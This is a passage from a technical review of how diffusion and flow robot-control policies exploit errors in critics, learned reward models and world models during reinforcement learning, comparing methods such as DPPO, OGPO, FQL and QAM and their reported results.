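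Sharp weighting also makes the policy copy any recorded action that the critic overrates, such as a poor grasp that held the cup by luck.

### Bounded weights and the contribution of selection

Liang and colleagues' own method, DIPOLE, keeps every weight between 0 and 1. It trains two policies on the same data. Writing x for A/β, the first weights each action by σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and so favours good actions, while the second uses 1 − σ(x) and favours bad ones. The sampler then combines their outputs:

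(1 + ω)·v(good) − ω·v(bad)

Since σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) = eˣ, the ideal result is the reference policy multiplied by σ(x)·exp(ωx). Engineers can therefore sharpen the preference after training by raising ω, without exploding weights. But the combination extrapolates past both policies, as classifier-free guidance does, so the chunks may no longer resemble recorded ones. It also only approximates the ideal policy, and works best when ω is small.

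Liang and colleagues tested DIPOLE on nine simulated movement and reaching tasks from ExORL, a benchmark whose data come from exploring agents. Without selecting the best of 32 samples, DIPOLE scored higher than CFGRL on only five of the nine tasks, although they say this version performs better. Most of the improvement came from selection, which raised the return from 679 to 910 on the walking task for a two-legged robot, for instance. A flow policy trained by plain imitation, with selection, beat DIPOLE without selection on all nine tasks.

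With selection by the critic, DIPOLE beat the imitation policy on seven tasks but did worse on the two in which an arm reaches for a target, scoring 117 against 193 on one and 110 against 181 on the other. This may be because weighted training leaves the critic fewer distinct actions to choose from, but Liang and colleagues did not measure the diversity of actions.

The DIPOLE paper also applies the method to a driving model with a billion parameters, using new simulated drives in each round of training. The reward was the benchmark's score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Training on one set of scenes raised the score on unseen test scenes from 88.3 to 89.7. Training on the test scenes raised it to 94.8, and the progress component from 82.5 to 94.2. Most of the 6.5-point gain was therefore specific to the scenes used in training. The other vehicles in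 this simulator don't react to the car, so the score can't measure whether faster progress would force other drivers to brake.

### Diffusion Q-learning and its balance parameter

Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Diffusion Q-learning, which later papers still use as a baseline. The policy generates an action in five denoising steps, the critic scores it, and the gradient of the score passes back through all five steps into the policy's weights. The loss is

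L = L_imitation − (η / mean|Q|) · E[Q(s,a)]

where a is the policy's own action and η sets the balance between imitation and the critic. Dividing by the average size of Q is meant to make η comparable between tasks with different reward scales.

Even so, the chosen values of η differ by a factor of 900:

| Tasks | η |
| --- | --- |
| Kitchen tasks | 0.005 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.1 to 0.15 |
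| Walking, hopping and running | 1.0 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 0.5 to 4.5 |

Wang and colleagues explain that the kitchen and hand tasks need a stronger pull toward the data. For example, human demonstrations for the hand tasks cover only a narrow range of actions. This fits the idea that critics are less reliable on narrow data, but part of the spread may come from the normalisation. If the best action is worth 1 more than the worst, the critic's push is a tenth as strong when Q averages 100 as when it averages 10. Wang and colleagues list only the values they chose, so their table doesn't show how far performance would fall at other values.

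The imitation loss protects the policy only if the policy can represent the data well. On three movement datasets, adding the critic term raised the diffusion policy's average score from 85.9 to 106.9, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Wang and colleagues then replaced the diffusion model with a conditional variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator that fits the data less closely. Adding the critic term to this policy lowered its average score from 79.9 to 76.6 and its score on the walking task from 102.5 to 50.5.

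They also stop training when the imitation loss starts to rise and use the checkpoint with the second- or third-lowest imitation loss. This guards against departure from the data and needs no trials. When they tested checkpoints in the simulator and kept the best, the average over the maze tasks rose from 69.6 to 75.4. Picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates this gain, but performance clearly depended on when training stopped.

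### Where to take the gradient

*Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) compares three ways of using the critic's gradient in training:

- Denoised guidance follows Diffusion Q-learning and scores the action that the policy produces.
- Hard guidance adds noise to a recorded action and takes the critic's gradient there, with equal strength at every noise level.
- Soft guidance does the same but multiplies the gradient by the noise level, so the push fades as the action becomes clean.

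Soft guidance is the paper's own method, DAC. It doesn't backpropagate through the denoising steps, so with five steps each update takes less than half as long as in Diffusion Q-learning. More importantly for overoptimisation, soft and hard guidance evaluate the critic close to recorded actions when the noise is low, while denoised guidance evaluates it at the actions the policy now generates, which may be far from the recorded ones.

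The comparison used three simulated robots. The "medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" from that agent's whole training history, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of partly trained and expert agents. The last column gives the scores Wang and colleagues reported for Diffusion Q-learning with their own settings.

| Dataset | Denoised | Hard | Soft | Diffusion Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
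| Walker, medium | 8.4 | 85.2 | 96.8 | 87.0 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 95.4 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 95.5 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 5.9 | 110.4 | 113.6 | 110.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 17.8 | 103.1 | 101.2 | 90.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 105.0 | 103.8 | 103.1 | 101.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 49.5 | 110.2 | 111.7 | 111.1 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 71.9 | 59.5 | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-replay | 56.7 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 47.8 |
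| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 1.8 | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.8 |

Denoised guidance failed badly on five of the nine datasets. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* attributes this to out-of-distribution actions, and the pattern of failures supports that explanation. All five came from medium or medium-expert data, while the more varied medium-replay data gave good results with every robot. On the medium data for Half-Cheetah, denoised guidance had the highest score, perhaps because that robot tolerates unusual actions. Moving away from the data can therefore improve a policy, despite the risk.

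The last column shows that this kind of gradient doesn't have to fail. Diffusion Q-learning also scores the policy's own actions, and it did well on all five datasets where denoised guidance collapsed. The DAC experiment changed only the type of gradient and kept settings that had been chosen for soft guidance. It also measured performance at the end of training, whereas Wang and colleagues stopped when the imitation loss rose. Early stopping or a different balance between imitation and the critic might have prevented the collapse.

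A separate DAC experiment gives clearer evidence that a critic's score can rise while performance falls. DAC trains ten critics and lowers their average estimate in proportion to how much they disagree. When this reduction was too small on the medium walker data, the critics' values grew without limit and the policy failed to learn.

DAC trains the critic and the policy together, which can make the critic's errors larger. Suppose the critic slightly overrates a long stride. The policy moves toward that stride, and the critic then uses the policy's new action to estimate the value of the next state. The overestimate spreads to earlier states, which strengthens the push toward long strides. A policy trained against a frozen critic can exploit existing errors, but it can't enlarge them in this way.

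### Avoiding the long backward pass

Flow Q-learning (FQL) uses a second policy to avoid backpropagating through the sampling steps. An ordinary flow policy first learns to imitate the data. A one-step network f then maps the same random vector z directly to an action, with the loss

α‖f(s,z) − a_ref(s,z)‖² − Q(s, f(s,z))

where a_ref is the flow policy's action for that z. A larger α means closer imitation.

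In the reaching-arm example, where the proxy reward equals a, this loss moves every action by 1/(2α). The exponential tilt gives the same result at w = 1/(2α). True reward peaks at α = 0.25, and halving the imitation weight to α = 0.125 removes the whole gain over imitation.

Q-learning with adjoint matching (QAM) adapts a method for fine-tuning image generators and other flow models. The policy generates a chunk with extra noise in the sampler. The algorithm computes the critic's gradient at the finished chunk and carries it back through the sampling steps using the derivatives of the unchanged reference policy. It then trains the new policy by regression to add the resulting correction to the reference velocity at each step. In theory, this gives exactly the exponential tilt, so the only remaining errors are the critic's.

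### Both families with the same critic

Frans and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two families. They trained one critic per task by implicit Q-learning, which uses only recorded actions, and used it for every method. The critic therefore couldn't change in response to the policy. The table shows the averages of their success rates in per cent.

| Training method | OGBench, nine tasks | Robomimic, eight tasks |
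| --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage weighting, Gaussian policy | 21.3 | Not tested |
| Advantage weighting, diffusion policy | 27.8 | 45.6 |
| Critic gradient, no diffusion (DDPG) | 2.4 | Not tested |
| FQL | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| CFGRL | 36.8 | 56.3 |

On Robomimic, whose data are human demonstrations, weighted diffusion did better than FQL on six tasks and tied on two. On OGBench, their averages were almost equal, but results on individual tasks differed widely. FQL scored 37.5% in one maze, compared with 5.0% for weighted diffusion, while weighted diffusion scored 35.8% on a task with several objects, where FQL scored zero. CFGRL had the highest average on both benchmarks. Like weighted diffusion, it trains only on recorded actions, but it gives every example equal weight, so a few high-advantage actions can't dominate a batch.

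FQL may have done poorly here partly because of the set-up. It normally trains its critic alongside the policy, and Frans and colleagues tried imitation weights only up to 100. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, FQL succeeded 56% of the time across five versions of the task with several objects, on which it scored zero here. With just four training runs per task, some of the other differences could also be due to chance.

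Older results favour critic gradients, but they don't isolate the effect of the training loss. On nine simulated movement datasets, Diffusion Q-learning averaged 88.0, compared with 77.0 for implicit Q-learning with an advantage-weighted Gaussian policy. The two methods used different critics and different kinds of policy, and Diffusion Q-learning also draws 50 actions at test time and uses its critic to choose which one to execute.

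### Two failures of adjoint matching

QAM is usually one of the better methods, but it did poorly when Zhou and colleagues enlarged the policy and critic together. They tested three network sizes on tasks where an arm rearranges three cubes. From 0.8 to 3.2 million parameters, QAM did not improve, while QGF's success rose almost fourfold. At 12.7 million parameters, both methods got worse, and QAM could no longer complete the tasks.

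Zhou and colleagues call this overfitting. QAM's policy training can't be the whole cause, because QGF also declined and it never trains its policy against the critic. The larger critic may have been less accurate, or the larger policy may have memorised its data. QAM's complete failure suggests that training against the critic worsened the decline, but without the critic's scores for QAM's actions, we can't tell whether the problem was overoptimisation or unstable training. The policy exploited the critic if those scores were high, but failed to optimise even the proxy if they were low.

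Zhou and colleagues also took the critic that QAM trains alongside its policy and used it in QGF to guide an imitation policy. Over 20 tasks, the guided policy did better than QAM's own policy. This suggests that the critic held useful information that QAM's training had not built into its policy, which fits under-tuned or unstable training better than too much optimisation.

The second poor result comes from Kim and colleagues, who used QAM to fine-tune MolmoAct2 and got a policy that did worse than the pretrained one. Overoptimisation is more plausible here, because best-of-N with the same critic design had also made MolmoAct2 collapse. Yet guidance with such a critic did no harm. QAM's strength may have been set too high, since it is fixed during training, whereas guidance is easy to weaken at run time. Fine-tuning can also damage a large pretrained model for reasons unrelated to the reward.

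Researchers could check for that kind of damage by running QAM with the critic's gradient set to zero, which should leave the policy as good as before. If success still fell, the training procedure would be the cause. If it didn't, they could increase the gradient's strength in stages and record both success and the critic's score. Until someone does this, neither result is good evidence of overoptimisation.

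### Which family exploits the critic more

Critic-gradient training probably exploits critic errors more than reward weighting does. It can move the policy to actions outside the data, and the critic's errors can grow when it learns from those actions. The collapses under denoised guidance and the runaway critic values in DAC are both consistent with this. When reward weighting fails, it is typically because the policy learns from too few examples and improves less than it could.

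The evidence on the size of the difference is much weaker. Frans and colleagues held the critic fixed but reported only success rates, so FQL's lower scores on Robomimic could reflect poor tuning. Most other comparisons change the critic, the policy or the amount of selection at the same time. To measure the difference, researchers would have to train both families against the same frozen critic at several optimisation strengths, then compare success rates at equal critic scores.

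## Online reinforcement learning in simulation

In online training, the policy acts in a simulator and can learn either directly from the simulator's task reward or from a critic. New attempts keep correcting the critic, which does not happen in offline training, but the policy may exploit an error before new attempts correct it.

### Each denoising step as a decision

Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, showed how to train a diffusion policy directly on a simulator's reward. Their method, DPPO, treats an episode as a chain of denoising decisions. Each decision draws a slightly cleaner chunk of actions from a normal distribution whose mean the network predicts. The probability of each decision is therefore simple to calculate, unlike the probability of a finished chunk. With ten denoising steps per chunk and 50 chunks, the chain has 500 decisions,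 and only the last decision in each chunk moves the robot and can earn reward.

All the steps that produced a chunk share the credit for it, with less going to the noisier ones:

A_k = γᵏ · (G − V(s))

Here G is the return the robot earned from that chunk onward, V(s) is a learned estimate of the usual return from that state, k is the number of denoising steps still to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. DPPO makes a step more likely if its A_k is positive and less likely if it is negative, and it limits how far one update can change the probabilities. In this simple form, an error in V(s) changes the credit for every action in a state equally, so it can't make a bad action look better than a good one, but an error in a critic that scores individual actions can.

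### Results and the comparison with reward weighting

Ren and colleagues used DPPO to fine-tune imitation policies on Robomimic, where the reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. DPPO reached nearly 100% success on the two easiest tasks and over 90% on Transport, in which two arms pass an object between them. *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later compared DPPO with several alternatives on the same tasks. The table gives final success rates in per cent.

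| Training method | Lift | Can | Square | Transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward weighting | 98 | 89 | 86 | 0 |
| Advantage weighting | 88 | 27 | 39 | 7 |
| Diffusion Q-learning | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPPO | 100 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| DIA | 100 | 98 | 98 | 91 |

Ren and colleagues had found much the same with their own versions of the two weighted methods. Reward weighting was surprisingly strong on the three easier tasks but fell behind on Transport. They suggest that the critic-based methods fail because inaccurate Q-values reduce a decent policy's success rate to zero. With a sparse reward, a policy that never succeeds gets no signal that would correct the critic or help the policy recover.

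### Exploration near the data

DPPO has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Ren and colleagues say it doesn't need one because its exploration stays near the demonstrations. A diffusion policy adds noise at every denoising step, and the later steps pull the action chunk back toward movements that resemble the data, whereas a Gaussian policy adds noise only once, to the finished action. In a task where an arm crosses a table between obstacles, DPPO's trial paths spread widely around the demonstrated routes, while a Gaussian policy's paths were less structured.

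Those plots come from the first iteration of fine-tuning, before the reward has had much effect, so they show where DPPO starts exploring and not where it ends up. Sohal and colleagues provide the later picture. On the same obstacle task, DPPO's trained policy still followed the curved paths of the imitation policy, while their own method, DIA, found more direct ones. (DIA also estimates the value of half-denoised chunks, so each denoising step gets its own credit.)

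In one kitchen experiment, the robot had to complete four subtasks, but no demonstration contained all four. DIA completed the full sequence in 69% of attempts, while DPPO, which stayed closer to the data, never completed it. Moving as far from the data as DIA did would be risky in offline training, but here the simulator scores every new action correctly by its own rules, and moving further away raised true success.

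### What can go wrong when the reward is exact

Even when the reward is exact, the policy learns from a limited number of attempts. DPPO sets a minimum on the noise in each denoising step. When Ren and colleagues lowered this minimum on the Square task, the policy collapsed. They conjecture that it had over-optimised a batch of attempts that covered too few states and actions. If they are right, the reward in the latest batch was the proxy, and the policy fitted chance successes as well as skilful ones.

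*DiPLO* (Omar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) removed DPPO's additional exploration noise when training a humanoid robot, because the noise produced unstable motions that the robot's controller couldn't follow. A task-completion reward also does nothing to encourage smooth motion. *REFINE-DP* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse reward to raise a humanoid's task success, and reduced jitter by training the low-level controller at the same time.

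Ren and colleagues report a striking example of reliance on a simulator, though it involves a Gaussian baseline and not a diffusion policy. After fine-tuning, the baseline succeeded in 88% of simulated furniture-assembly attempts but in none on the physical robot, where its movements were jittery.

### Two rewards for the same humanoid

The DiPLO experiments show how fine-tuning affects a quantity that the reward omits. A diffusion planner generates a motion for a humanoid carrying a box, and a separate, frozen tracking controller tries to execute it. Omar and colleagues fine-tuned the same planner with two different rewards. One rewards the robot for staying close to a reference motion adapted from a human recording, and the other for bringing the box near its target pose and staying upright.

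| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Reference-motion reward | Goal reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | 51.9% | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Body tracking error | 8.5 cm | 4.3 cm | 8.0 cm |
| Box position error | 12.6 cm | 5.0 cm | 7.2 cm |
| Box orientation error | 14.0° | 5.8° | 7.5° |

The errors measure the gap between planned and executed motion. The difference in task success is well within the margin of error, but the difference in body tracking exceeds it. With the goal reward, the planner kept producing movements that the controller missed by about 8 cm. This isn't overoptimisation, since no measure ended up worse than before fine-tuning. But two policies with similar success rates can move quite differently, and a designer who looked only at task success would not have noticed.

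The planner could also exploit the goal reward's term for staying upright. This term is worth up to 1 point per chunk and the term for the box's pose up to 5, but the pose term shrinks quickly with distance from the target. A correctly oriented box that stays 15 cm away, at the edge of what counts as success, earns only about 0.12. A robot that stood still would therefore collect most of the available reward until the box was almost in place. The rise in task success shows that the planner did not learn to just stand still. It started from a policy that already succeeded half the time, so it had often received the larger pose reward, which might not have happened with a weaker starting policy.

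Rewarding closeness to the reference motions gave a 96.4% success rate, even though this reward looks like the worse proxy. The controller succeeded only 53% of the time when it followed those motions directly. The reward probably worked because it is based on what the robot does, not what the planner proposes. The planner can learn to propose whatever the controller will turn into the right movement.

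### A critic that keeps learning

DPPO needs many simulated attempts because it discards old ones after each update. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) keeps every attempt and trains an ensemble of critics on them all. It then updates the policy without further simulation. It picks a stored state, has the policy generate a group of chunks for it, and scores each one with the critics. Chunks that score above the group's average become more likely, through the same step-by-step probabilities as in DPPO. On two Robomimic tasks, DPPO took about ten times as long to match the success rate of OGPO+, an improved version of OGPO.

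OGPO resembles the GRPO training used for image generators, with a critic as the reward model. Patil and colleagues report that it over-exploits the critic, even though it never uses the critic's gradient.

The first problem is haste, because the reward is −1 for every step until the task is complete. Successful attempts quickly became shorter early in training. Success rates then oscillated on ToolHang, a precise insertion task, and levelled off on Transport.

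Patil and colleagues attribute this to the critic, but it could also happen with an accurate critic. Suppose the reward is −1 per step and an episode ends after 500 steps. A careful policy that takes 200 steps and succeeds 95% of the time has an average return of −(0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 500) = −215. A hurried one that takes 150 steps and succeeds 88% of the time has an average return of −192. The hurried policy has the higher return even though it fails more than twice as often, so the fault would be in the reward. An extra penalty of more than about 330 for each failure would reverse the order, which is one reason Amin and colleagues used a large failure penalty. To tell the two causes apart, researchers could plot the actual return next to the success rate. The reward is at fault if the return rises while the success rate falls, and the critic is at fault if its predictions rise while the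 return falls.

The second symptom appears with camera images. On the Square task, Patil and colleagues gave either the exact simulator state or image features to the policy and to the critic, in all four combinations. Training worked whenever the critic received the exact state, even if the policy received only images, and failed whenever the critic received images. This is fairly convincing evidence that the problem lies in the critic, but it doesn't prove that the policy exploited the critic's errors. A critic that had learned nothing useful would also make training fail, and for this comparison they report success but not the critic's scores.

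Patil and colleagues found better evidence of critic error when they ran 32 attempts at early, middle and late stages of training and compared the critics' predictions with the returns. Plain OGPO's predictions swung between too high and too low. A policy that favours high scores will tend to choose actions the critics overestimate. Trying those actions supplies data that corrects the overestimates, but the cycle can then start again with a different error. One would expect this cycle to make success oscillate, as it did on ToolHang.

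### The fixes and their ablations

OGPO+ adds an imitation loss on actions from successful episodes only. Patil and colleagues consider this the most important change to plain OGPO. On ToolHang, it sped up learning and raised the final success rate, while best-of-N selection added little and could make the oscillations worse. The imitation loss treats slow and fast successes alike, so it counteracts haste whether the critic or the reward causes it. However, it relies on the simulator's definition of success. If the policy found a way to trigger the success check without doing the task, the method would store those actions and train the policy to imitate them.

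The second fix, conservative advantages, uses disagreement among the critics in the ensemble. Each critic estimates how much better a chunk is than the group's average. If all the critics agree on the sign, the policy learns from the estimate closest to zero; otherwise it learns nothing from that chunk. Estimates of +5, +2 and +8 become +2, while +3, −1 and +2 become 0. This largely removed the drop in success that often follows the switch from imitation to online training, and it kept the critics' predictions closer to the actual returns. With camera images, imitating successes was not enough for training to converge, but conservative advantages made it stable. The method can't help with an error that every critic shares, and shared errors are a real possibility when all the critics learn from the same attempts.

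The third fix reduces the variance of Q by averaging the critic's training target over several sampled next actions instead of the usual one. It always helped a little, mostly with images, but it did not ease the trade-off between speed and success, and it improved the failing image critics only modestly. That makes sense, since averaging reduces random noise in the target but not consistent bias.

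Patil and colleagues also tried weaker ways of pushing the policy toward actions the critic scores highly. Weighting the ordinary imitation loss by advantage failed across the Robomimic tasks. Another variant kept OGPO's update but ignored chunks with below-average scores. It did about as well as OGPO on Square and ToolHang but worse on Transport, where they think the policy has to unlearn bad behaviour from the demonstrations. This may also be why reward weighting failed on Transport in the earlier comparison, since it can copy good actions more often but never actively discourages bad ones. Overall, the method that exploited the critic most aggressively gave the best results once the fixes were in place.

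### Do the sampled actions become more alike?

*Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* plots candidate actions for the Half-Cheetah running task at successive stages of training and shows that they cover a smaller and smaller area. The paper argues that choosing the candidate that the critic scores highest therefore improves the policy less and less. This may limit overoptimisation as well as progress.

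As the real differences between candidates shrink, the critic's errors account for more of the differences in their scores. Many GRPO methods divide each advantage by the spread of scores within the group, which would magnify those errors. This could explain why Patil and colleagues found that the division made OGPO worse.

They also report the opposite trend in diversity. In PushT, where the policy pushes a T-shaped block to a target, 50 plotted attempts by OGPO still showed a wide range of routes. On ToolHang, they sampled 64 actions in each of two states. The actions clustered in the state that demanded precision but stayed spread out in the more forgiving one, along directions where the critic's score hardly changed. This diversity is desirable, provided the critic's scores are accurate along those directions.

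Omar and colleagues attribute the slightly lower success of a DPPO-style update (94.0%, against 96.4% for one that rewards randomness) to "severe mode collapse". But they did not measure diversity here, the gap is within the margin of error, and their DPPO-style update omitted the extra noise that DPPO normally uses. The evidence on diversity loss is mostly a few two-dimensional plots from different tasks. It supports the claim that actions become more concentrated in some states, but not that diffusion policies generally lose useful alternatives.

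### Why so few reports of hacking

On Robomimic, the simulator's success check determines both the training reward and the reported success rate. If the check has a flaw, a policy that exploits it scores higher on both. Hacking and successful optimisation can therefore produce the same results, so the absence of reported hacking is weak evidence that hacking is rare.

In PushT, a high success rate can hide unrealistic behaviour. The simulated physics allows actions of unlimited size, and the reward depends only on time. OGPO learned to make larger movements than the other methods and finished in fewer steps, with full success, but a physical arm could not follow arbitrarily large commands. When Patil and colleagues added a penalty on the size of each action, the policy took smaller steps and dropped many of its routes. Few people would call the original behaviour a hack, since it completes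 the task, but it depends on a quirk of the simulator.

The large movements also come closest to a positive result on the recurrence test, because they are a repeated, high-scoring behaviour that became visible only when someone plotted the attempts. The held-out test gives a partial positive for OGPO, whose attempts became shorter while success stalled or oscillated. As a separate measure, Ren and colleagues added noise to the actions of policies already trained on the simulator's reward, and DPPO's policy was more robust than the Gaussian one.

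The departure test is the least useful of the four here because distance from the demonstrations can't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. DIA moved further from the demonstrations than DPPO and succeeded more often, but OGPO's large PushT movements also left the demonstrated range and would fail on a real arm. The diversity test has the same problem and would need a follow-up, such as blocking the route the policy uses most and counting how often it still succeeds.

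## Learned reward models and world models as the training signal

A simulator records whether a cup is on a tray, but a physical robot has only its camera images, so a person or a neural network has to judge from them whether the task succeeded. The failures seen in fine-tuning image generators are more likely to recur when a network provides the reward than when a simulator computes it exactly.

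### How a reward model scores a robot video

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model as a general-purpose judge. It receives the instruction and a video of the whole attempt, and returns a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction changed, 3 means the robot made good progress but missed a major requirement, and 5 means it met every requirement.

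Public robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, so a reward model trained on them has few examples of failure to learn from. Lee and colleagues therefore turned successful videos into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, they relabelled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a failed attempt to clean the pot. When they trained their smaller model without these artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

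Their benchmark contains 2,831 videos with human-checked scores, covering 14 types of robot. Of the 22 models they tested, their own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.69, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robotics data, had an error of 0.91. No model did well everywhere. The best one's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos but 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot.

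### Reward accuracy and policy improvement

Lee and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy matters for training diffusion policies on three simulated Robomimic tasks. They took reward models from different stages of training, measured each one's error on held-out videos, and then used each one to improve policies with reinforcement learning. Their method keeps the policy's weights fixed and learns which starting noise to give it. More accurate reward models led to higher true success, with a correlation of 0.83.

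This shows that better judges tend to produce better policies, but it is weaker evidence about overoptimisation. The held-out videos didn't come from a policy that was optimising the judge's score, and a judge can be accurate on ordinary attempts but wrong about the unusual ones that optimisation finds. Average error also counts low scores for successes and high scores for failures equally, although the first slow learning down and the second give the policy something to exploit.

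Lee and colleagues then trained a diffusion policy on a physical arm, using two unseen tasks. The table gives success over 20 trials.

| Reward during training | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human success labels | 75% | 90% |
| Their 8-billion-parameter model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate reward model gave the better policy on both tasks. With only two models, though, the policies' ranking would match the benchmark's half the time by chance. Testing GPT-5 mini as a third would have been informative, because its error on benchmark videos from the dataset that trained this policy was 0.53, compared with 0.77 for Lee and colleagues' model. The gaps between their model and human labels are small enough to be due to chance. The improvement with Gemini on the drawer task, from 10%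 to 45%, is substantial, though Lee and colleagues describe it as minimal.

A policy could exploit some of Gemini's mistakes. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to one side and the drawer stayed shut, and to another that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the drawer video, its description included a grasp and a pull that the video did not show. It also gave only 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer.

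A policy trained on these scores could learn to hold the monkey over the towel and stop. The 10% success rate is consistent with this, but also with a reward so noisy that the policy learned almost nothing. Lee and colleagues documented the scoring errors but did not test whether the policy had learned to exploit them. Plotting Gemini's scores alongside human labels over the course of training would show which explanation is correct.

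### A reward learned from human preferences

In *FDPP* (Fine-tuning Diffusion Policy with Human Preference), Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) used a learned reward to change how a robot does a task it can already do. In the block-pushing task PushT, they wanted the robot to stay out of one corner of the table. In two block-stacking experiments, they wanted the blocks centred or their edges aligned.

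A person looked at pairs of states from the policy's own attempts and marked the better one. For each preference, 1,024 labelled pairs trained a reward r under the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred:

P(s₁ preferred to s₀) = exp(r(s₁)) / (exp(r(s₀)) + exp(r(s₁)))

The reward of an action chunk is the sum of r over the states the robot passes through while executing it. Chen and colleagues then trained the policy with policy gradients, as in DPPO.

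The robot's behaviour shifted towards all three preferences. In stacking, the final distance between the blocks' centres fell from 3.9 to 0.9 cm, and the final misalignment fell from 33° to 21°. Stacking success rose slightly, from 88% to 92% and 96%, because neatly stacked blocks are also more stable. In PushT, the robot's paths moved to the other side of the table. Success fell from 98% to 90%, and the average attempt took 120 steps instead of 58, because the robot had to take a longer route.

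The PushT reward does not measure what happens to the block, so a robot that held its arm in a highly rated position and never touched the block would score very well. To keep the policy doing the task, FDPP penalises KL divergence from the original policy. The divergence between finished action chunks has no simple formula, so Chen and colleagues add up the divergence at every denoising step, which gives an upper bound, and multiply the sum by a weight α.

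They tried values of α from 0.5 down to 0. At 0.5 the policy hardly changed. As α shrank, its paths followed the learned reward more closely, and at small values its success at pushing the block dropped sharply. This is a clear case of overoptimisation in a diffusion policy, because the experiment varied the optimisation pressure in stages and measured the true reward at each one. Plotting the learned reward next to success would have made it clearer still. In stacking, where the preference and the task mostly agree, α had no such simple effect.

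The problem was what the reward left out. Chen and colleagues' map of the PushT reward shows values near zero wherever the training data had no samples. These values were lower than those on the favoured side, so the reward did not steer the policy towards unfamiliar places. A different network might have assigned high values there, and the policy could then have exploited a genuine error in the reward model as well.

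### Sixteen imagined paths on one depth image

A hand-written formula can also judge imagined outcomes. Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, fine-tuned a diffusion policy that steers a wheeled robot through furnished rooms. At each decision, the policy generates 16 candidate paths of 24 waypoints each. The computer turns the current depth image into a flat map of obstacles and scores every path on it, without driving any of them. Leaving out three small terms, the score is

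10 · (path ends within 0.3 m of the goal) + 3 · (progress toward the goal) − 5 · (share of waypoints inside obstacles) − 1 · (share inside the safety margin around obstacles)

Sheng and colleagues then trained the policy on these scores with GRPO.

The weights can be exploited because a path with every waypoint inside an obstacle loses only 6 points, while ending at the goal earns 10. If the goal is just behind a wall and the route around it is too long for 24 waypoints, a path straight through the wall scores higher than every safe path.

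Even so, success in unseen rooms rose from 52.0% to 58.7%. The candidates came from a policy that had already learned to avoid obstacles, so paths through walls may have been too rare for GRPO to reinforce. Sheng and colleagues also updated only 7% of the network's parameters. When they updated all of them, success averaged 52.0%, no better than before training, and varied much more between runs. They used no KL penalty and say that removing it helped, but their tables don't include a run with the penalty for comparison.

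They also chose the best checkpoint by the proxy reward, so plotting that reward against success would have directly tested for overoptimisation, but they don't include such a plot. After training, the 16 paths lay close together, which they interpret as confidence. This could also be the first sign of lost diversity, although less varied paths are still an improvement if they are safer.

On a four-legged robot, success rose from 10 to 14 out of 20, which could be chance. In one failure, the fine-tuned policy tried to go under a table that was too low, possibly because the reward has no term for headroom. A single failure isn't enough to show that training made such attempts more common. Sheng and colleagues propose adding a headroom term to the reward.

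### Training inside a world model

A world model replaces the simulator as well as the reward. The policy receives a real starting image and outputs an action chunk. A video model predicts the frames that would follow, the policy outputs another chunk based on those frames, and this repeats until the attempt ends. A reward model then classifies the attempt as a success or failure from the predicted video.

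The policy can now exploit errors in either network. For example, if a drawer opened in nearly every training video where the gripper reached its handle, the video model will probably show it opening even when the gripper only brushes past.

*VLAW* (2026) lists this over-optimism among the main difficulties with learned world models and attributes it to training data made up mostly of successes. *GroundedDream* (2026) measures it directly by comparing several checkpoints of one policy in a simulator and in three world models, from matched starting conditions. Two of the world models consistently overestimated success, especially for the weaker checkpoints, so bad policies looked more like good ones.

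Under GRPO, overestimation does damage only when it changes which attempts look better than others. *ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bonus shared by every attempt in a group cancels out. If a world model shows eight failed attempts as eight successes, the policy learns nothing from them, but if it shows only two of the eight as successes, the policy learns to repeat those two.

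### Why some exploitation is almost unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards to world models. A learned model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies, π and π′, in the wrong order:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′), but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that at least one policy in the set would stay in it after any slight change to its action probabilities. On such a set, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly by their real performance, or all the policies are equally good in reality or in the model.

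The proof can be pictured by treating a policy's value as the height of a landscape, with one landscape for reality and one for the model. If the two landscapes slope in different directions at some policy, some small step goes uphill in the model and downhill in reality, so the model misranks the policies at the two ends of that step. If the slopes point the same way everywhere, the two landscapes rank all policies alike. The theorem also holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so restricting training to good policies doesn't help.

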